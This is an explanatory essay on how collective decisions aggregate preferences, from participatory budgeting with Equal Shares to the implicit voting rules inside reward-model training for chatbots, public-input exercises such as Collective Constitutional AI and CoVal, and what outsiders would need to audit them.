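Suppose 100 residents have €100,000 to spend. Sixty of them support both a sports hall and a running track, which cost €50,000 each, and the other 40 support a €40,000 library. The usual method funds both sports projects and leaves the library's supporters with nothing. Under Equal Shares, each resident controls €1,000. The 60 can pay for one of their projects and have €10,000 left, which is not enough for the other. The 40 can pay for the library. The city still needs a rule for the remaining €10,000.

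Equal Shares gives losing voters a specific reason for the outcome, such as that their project cost €50,000 and its supporters had only €10,000 left. They can check these figures, but they may still dispute the principle that 40% of the voters should control 40% of the money. Anyone who accepts that principle has a reason to prefer Equal Shares, while a majority that believes it is entitled to decide the whole budget has a reason to prefer the usual method.

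*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that methods designed for fair compromises funded 23.8% more projects than the standard majoritarian method on the same budget, and represented citizens' preferences 21.9% better on average. After voting, 26% more citizens preferred these methods than before, and 44% more considered them fairer. Altruism and a willingness to compromise helped explain the change.

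The change in opinion is encouraging because some of these citizens supported projects that lost. But comparing attitudes before and after a vote cannot by itself separate the effect of the method from the effect of taking part or of seeing a long list of winning projects. The number of funded projects is also a poor measure of success on its own, since a city can fund more by choosing smaller ones.

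People can be satisfied with a voting method they only partly understand. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a variant of Equal Shares that combines people's individual votes with the priorities they set as groups. Almost 94% of participants were satisfied with their opportunities to take part, though they disagreed about how much influence they had. Many simply trusted the method's proportional logic and found that this took away the pressure to get every decision right. This trust makes voting easier, but it would reassure people just as much if someone had entered the wrong budget.

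### From an objection to a changed result

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues compared giving people information about a decision with giving them control over it. In their laboratory study, groups used software to divide goods among their members. Participants first learned which standards of fairness the software applied, then saw how each person's preferences had led to the division, and finally could adjust the division together.

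Learning the standards did not by itself make the division seem fairer to people. Seeing how their preferences had led to the division made some think it fairer and others less fair. Having the chance to change it made it seem fairer to all of them. When they discussed changes, they discovered how hard it was to satisfy everyone, and they could take account of circumstances that the software had missed. The participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* wanted to know who had voted and how, and why proposals had passed or failed. They also asked for similar control, in the form of an option to vote again.

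A small group dividing goods can reopen its decision in minutes without anyone's permission, but a rejected applicant or a defeated candidate has to persuade an official, a board or a court. Apart from Lee and colleagues' study, the experiments above measured what people understood, felt or preferred, and did not give them a decision they could overturn. They provide no estimate of how often an explanation leads to a successful challenge.

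People found the errors in Oakland's school election, Boston's exam school admissions and the lung score's points for blood type by comparing the outcome with a rule or a prediction. Explanations designed to reassure people played no obvious part. These cases provide some evidence about how people find errors, but they became public because someone found a mistake, so they cannot show how many mistakes go unnoticed.

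An experiment could measure this more directly. Researchers could plant errors in some of the decisions, give explanations to half of the participants, and let everyone appeal to a reviewer who could change the result. They would count how many wrong decisions participants got overturned and how many correct ones they disputed. An explanation that reduced both kinds of appeal equally would score well on a measure of acceptance but leave more errors uncorrected.

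## The unstated aggregation method in AI training

A family that appeals a school placement can at least name the rule that should have decided it. Companies that train AI chatbots also combine many people's judgments into a single result, but their methods come from statistics and don't look like voting rules.

The best known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which can score any answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports that models trained with humans in the loop became the default in January 2022 for software developers who build on the company's systems.

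When raters disagree, no single set of reward model scores can match everyone's choices, so the fitting procedure determines how much each view counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this step as a problem of social choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise, acts as an aggregation rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral. It also argues that machine learning systems often combine preferences "without explicit normative scrutiny".

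### Why the standard fit ranks answers by Borda score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

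The theorem in Halpern and colleagues' survey assumes an ideal case in which the developer knows, for every pair of candidate answers to a question, what share of the population prefers each. It also assumes that each answer can have any score regardless of the others' scores, and that some set of finite scores fits best. The best-fitting scores then rank the answers in exactly the same order as their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen candidate. If all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, this gives the same order as counting points by rank.

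The proof has three steps:

1. At the best fit, no small change to any one score can improve it. Calculus turns this into a simple condition: each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
2. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival. A single rising curve therefore connects scores to average win rates, and it is the same curve for all the answers.
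3. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and the reverse.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first step's condition in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### An answer that most raters would reject

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The fit produces these predictions:

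| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B's Borda score is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, A's is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and C's is 0.4. The predictions add up to the same totals, as the proof requires, but they wrongly put B ahead of A. If C's reward is 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's is about 1.55, so B gets the higher reward although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

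B wins only because C is included, even though everyone prefers B to C. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. A supporter of the Borda count can defend the result, since 40% of raters put A last and nobody puts B below second place. The usual criticism of such a rule, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

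Now suppose that, before fitting the model, the developer replaces each set of choices with the majority's answer. The data then show only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. No finite scores fit these labels best, because the fit keeps improving as the scores move apart, but the order is A, B, C. The fit now follows Copeland's method, since A wins two contests, B one and C none. This apparent tidying of the data replaces a preference for broad acceptability with a preference for majority support. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the data in this way and treat the size of the majority as noise.

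The last stage of training can make a small difference in reward matter much more. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

original chance × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A and B at first, then with β = 1 it ends up giving B about 1.4 times as often as A, and with β = 10 about 21 times as often. A council elected by the Borda count would still have members whom a minority supported. A chatbot that has trained hard on a single reward may almost never give the runner-up's answer.

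### Near-duplicates and unanimous raters

A ballot lists a fixed set of candidates, but a language model generates the answers that raters compare, and it may phrase the same answer in several ways. Suppose raters' preferences stay the same, but the sample now contains A and three paraphrases of it, and raters split evenly between the four versions. Each version of A now has 2.7 Borda points and B has 2.6, so A overtakes B. Adding three paraphrases of B instead would also put A first, by 3.0 to 2.9. In both cases, comparisons between A and B make up more of the total, and comparisons with C make up less.

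Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others in the sample. Someone has to choose how to measure that similarity. An engineer may consider a blunt refusal and a sympathetic one near-duplicates, while the person who asked may find them quite different.

Another problem is that a real reward model cannot score each answer separately. It uses one set of parameters for every answer to every question, which lets it score answers that no rater has seen but also means that improving the fit for some comparisons can worsen it for others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that in some cases every rater prefers one answer and the reward model still gives the other a higher score. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which the Borda count and all the other familiar voting rules satisfy. The proof does not show that such cases are common,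 and unanimity is rare anyway. But even a developer who wants the Borda count, and says so, may not get it.

### What pairwise choices leave out

Like ranked ballots, pairwise choices don't record how strongly anyone feels. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. Someone trying to protect the worst-off, for example, would treat these cases differently, but one choice per rater isn't enough to distinguish them.

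Researchers measure the resulting loss by a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average welfare any policy could achieve by the average welfare the method delivers, and take the worst case consistent with the choices. The result depends on η, a number that is high when raters nearly always choose the answer they like more. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that the standard method's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to its square. More reliable raters make the worst case worse because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Raters who sometimes pick the answer they like less do so more often when the preference is weak, so these lapses contain information about its strength.

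No method that receives one anonymous comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It drops the reward scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in one-to-one comparisons. In the 60/40 example it would always give A. If majorities form a cycle, it chooses among several answers with fixed probabilities. Its worst-case guarantee is the best possible, but it isn't the best method for every set of raters. If the 60% barely prefer A to B and the 40% detest A, B would produce more welfare.

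Developers can also collect more information. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell indifference from polarisation. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide can also help.

### Starting from a stated aim

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work in the opposite direction. They state an aim first and then derive what the AI should learn from it. They estimate each person's preferences separately, on the assumption that the person's welfare is a weighted sum of measurable features of the outcome. A person's welfare under a given model, Uᵢ, is how much better off that person is than if the AI had chosen between the options at random. A developer who wants to limit harm can then solve this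 problem:

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with Uᵢ at least b for every person i

The number b is a floor. Setting it at zero means nobody may do worse than under random choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which the people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight. Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, and stating a limit on harm is one way to set them.

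They tested several targets on choices that real people had made in four settings. In the kidney data, people chose between two patients who differed in features such as years of waiting and years of life gained. The other settings were deliveries of donated food, chatbot answers, and trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one group or another. One target was to decide each question as a randomly chosen participant would. Nobody can gain from misreporting their preferences under this rule, but it produces less total welfare than the best possible model:

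| Setting | What people mostly disagreed about | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | How much each feature matters | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | Which way a feature should count | 26.0% |
| Donated food | How much each feature matters | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Which way a feature should count | 41.8% |

The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. Whether the model maximised total welfare or used standard human feedback, some did worse than they would have under random choices. A welfare floor prevented this, but raising it lowered average welfare. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people whose tastes conflicted with everyone else's. The calculation measures the loss, but deciding whether protecting them justifies it requires a judgment about fairness.

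Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that with ordinary human feedback, if the questions in use resemble those in training, pooling everyone's choices has the same average effect on welfare as answering each question by copying the choice of one of its raters, picked at random. Whoever recruits the raters has therefore already chosen how much weight each person's preferences get. This result is compatible with the Borda result, since both follow from the way the fit matches average win rates. The results differ because the model in the proof chooses between answers with the probabilities that the fit predicts, while a chatbot trained hard on the reward nearly always gives the top answer. A developer who keeps no record of which rater made which choice can't estimate individual preferences later, and so can't guarantee anyone a minimum level of welfare.

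The method protects people only as far as the chosen features capture what they care about, and the chatbot experiment reduced every answer to 15 dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues say they make the consequences of each choice "explicit and contestable", but they leave open who should choose.

Unlike a city electing a mayor, a chatbot can also give different people different answers. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn a separate reward for each group, or adjust a shared one to each user. This suits questions that affect only the person asking, such as how formal a reply should be. But it could also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and it can't resolve who should get a kidney, which only one patient can have.

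### Disagreement as noise

Many developers would reject the comparison with voting. They would say that raters who disagree are mostly making mistakes about which answer is better, and that the reward model averages the mistakes out. This is the truth-tracking argument for a voting method, with raters in place of jurors. If it is right, much of the conflict above disappears. When all raters share one set of underlying scores and the Bradley-Terry model describes their errors, the answer with the higher score wins every one-to-one contest and also has the higher Borda score. Reducing the data to majority answers wouldn't change the order.

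The argument is good for arithmetic, working code and questions of fact, where a rater who prefers the wrong answer has overlooked something. Halpern and colleagues accept that the standard approach has succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree. Similarly, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a more intelligent model often needs fewer detailed rules in subjects with objective criteria, such as mathematics. But what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on "inherently value-laden decision-making", and OpenAI doesn't expect intelligence to settle the trade-offs.

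Data can help show which kind of disagreement a developer has. In the 60/40 example, one shared set of scores cannot produce the pattern across the three comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats C must equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. Here B always beats C, so A should always beat C too, but 40% of raters prefer C to A.

A single comparison that splits 60 to 40 is harder to interpret, and the simplest test is to ask the same people again. If everyone preferred A but chose wrongly 40% of the time, a rater who answered twice would give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In the kidney data, 23% of the comparisons repeated an earlier question, and people changed their answers on only 6.9% of these repeats, so they were not guessing. Some may have remembered their first answer, though. Consistency is also weaker evidence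 against factual mistakes than against random slips, because someone can make the same factual mistake twice.

On a question such as whether a chatbot should lecture someone who wants to start a tobacco company, a stable minority probably reflects real disagreement rather than a measurement problem. A developer who uses the majority's answer has decided against that minority and ought to be able to say why.

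### What developers publish about public input

Two companies have asked the public directly how their models should behave. One of them, Anthropic, ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. According to Anthropic's policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI*, the experiment's premise was that a few developers mainly set the values of AI models and the public has little say. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the participants as about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform for large discussions, to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting values. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, present the work as a response to a growing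 consensus that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave.

These documents are open about standing and measurement. Only Americans, not users elsewhere, had a say, and they expressed their views by voting on short statements. Aggregating those votes into one coherent document requires further decisions about how much support a statement needs, how to merge statements that overlap and how to handle those that conflict. A reader of the finished constitution can judge whether its rules are good, but needs the votes and the selection rule to check that the rules follow from what people wanted.

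*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each ranked four answers to each of five to 20 questions, which OpenAI had selected because the ideal response might be subjective. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

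Staff and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, and left disagreement among participants to future research. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched their intentions. The exercise was therefore a consultation, in which OpenAI used the public's views as evidence but made the decisions itself. OpenAI is candid about this and released the data.

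The most detailed disclosure is *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), which published a dataset from the same study, with 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria for a good answer. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could write their own. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total any answer could reach.

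The fourth root is a strong value judgment. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is 10. If 16 people give another criterion an average rating of 4, its weight is 4 × ⁴√16 = 8, so one enthusiast outweighs 16 people with a milder opinion. If the formula added up the ratings instead, the 16 would win by 64 to 10. Averaging also hides conflict, because a criterion that half the raters score 10 and the other half −10 has zero weight, just like one that nobody cares about.

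Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each question, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One question asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only those advantages, while others wanted it to discuss women's equality. The short version requires the model to mention equality, so the pruning settled the dispute in favor of the second group.

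To test the scores, the researchers compared them with a crowd ranking, made by averaging each answer's position across participants. They don't call this a Borda count, but it gives the same order. The scores matched the crowd's order in about three-quarters of comparisons but an individual's preference in only a little over 60%, a reminder of how much a crowd ranking leaves out.

### Whether an outsider could audit the method

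An outsider can audit much of CoVal because the formula and the ratings are public, and Hitzig and colleagues invite others to try different ways of combining the ratings. They suggest a form of sensitivity analysis, in which a critic removes a disputed criterion and checks whether the ranking of models changes. For example, a parent asks for help with talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One OpenAI model meets all four criteria and another meets two. One of the criteria the second model misses is telling parents to express unconditional love, which a critic may think a chatbot should not do. If that criterion is removed, the first model still leads, meeting all three remaining criteria while the second meets two.

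But Hitzig and colleagues present these scores as a diagnostic, so recomputing them does not show how OpenAI combines the judgments it trains its chatbots on. The Model Spec doesn't show this either, and isn't meant to. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", leaves out training details because they may change, and says it is not a complete account of how the company trains its models. A reader can learn from it how a chatbot should treat a question, but not who rated the answers or whether anyone reduced their choices to majorities before training.

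To audit the aggregation behind a deployed chatbot, an outsider would need at least the following:

- how the developer recruited the raters, and each rater's choices under a pseudonym
- the questions, and how the developer sampled the answers to compare
- every rule for cleaning the data, including any reduction to majority answers
- the loss function, and how strongly the final training pushes towards high rewards

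With the first three, an auditor could work out the Borda and Copeland winners for each question and see where they differ. Checking the actual rewards would also require the reward model, since its shared parameters can produce an order that neither method would give. An and Du list how to certify and audit learned methods among the field's open problems. They suggest using the axioms of social choice as an "audit vocabulary", but warn that a model which satisfies an axiom only approximately may fail without anyone noticing.

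Behaviour is easier to test. OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such checks can show that a chatbot breaks a published rule, but they are less useful for finding out how the developer weighted its raters' judgments, because several aggregation methods can lead to the same behaviour, just as several voting rules can elect the same person.

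### Whether written principles remove the aggregation step

Some developers rely less on raters and more on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ones. Halpern and colleagues argue that the problem of combining conflicting preferences then returns "one level up", since people disagree about which principles belong on the list and the principles conflict with one another. Baum and Slavkovik claim that aggregation relocates moral choices. Replacing raters with rules also relocates them, to whoever writes the rules.

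Anyone on OpenAI's staff can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. This makes the Model Spec a collective decision with a narrow electorate. OpenAI reports that contributors often reach real consensus, especially when they have to write down a trade-off precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete. This fits Sunstein's account of agreement on particulars.

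Writing the principles down, rather than leaving them in a reward model, lets readers find the trade-offs and object to them. The Model Spec tells models to be warm and also not to lie. When these conflict, it allows ordinary politeness but rules out white lies. Someone who thinks a kind lie is sometimes better can quote the rule and argue against it. A rater with the same view would have left only a few choices among many thousands, with no reason attached.

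Even when written rules are precise, a person or a model has to apply them. OpenAI found that different readings of a Model Spec sentence about requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could lead to different rankings of the same answers. The model that applied the Model Spec in OpenAI's survey had also been trained earlier on human preference data, which OpenAI thinks probably influenced its reading. The raters whom the written rules were supposed to replace may therefore still affect the result through that model.
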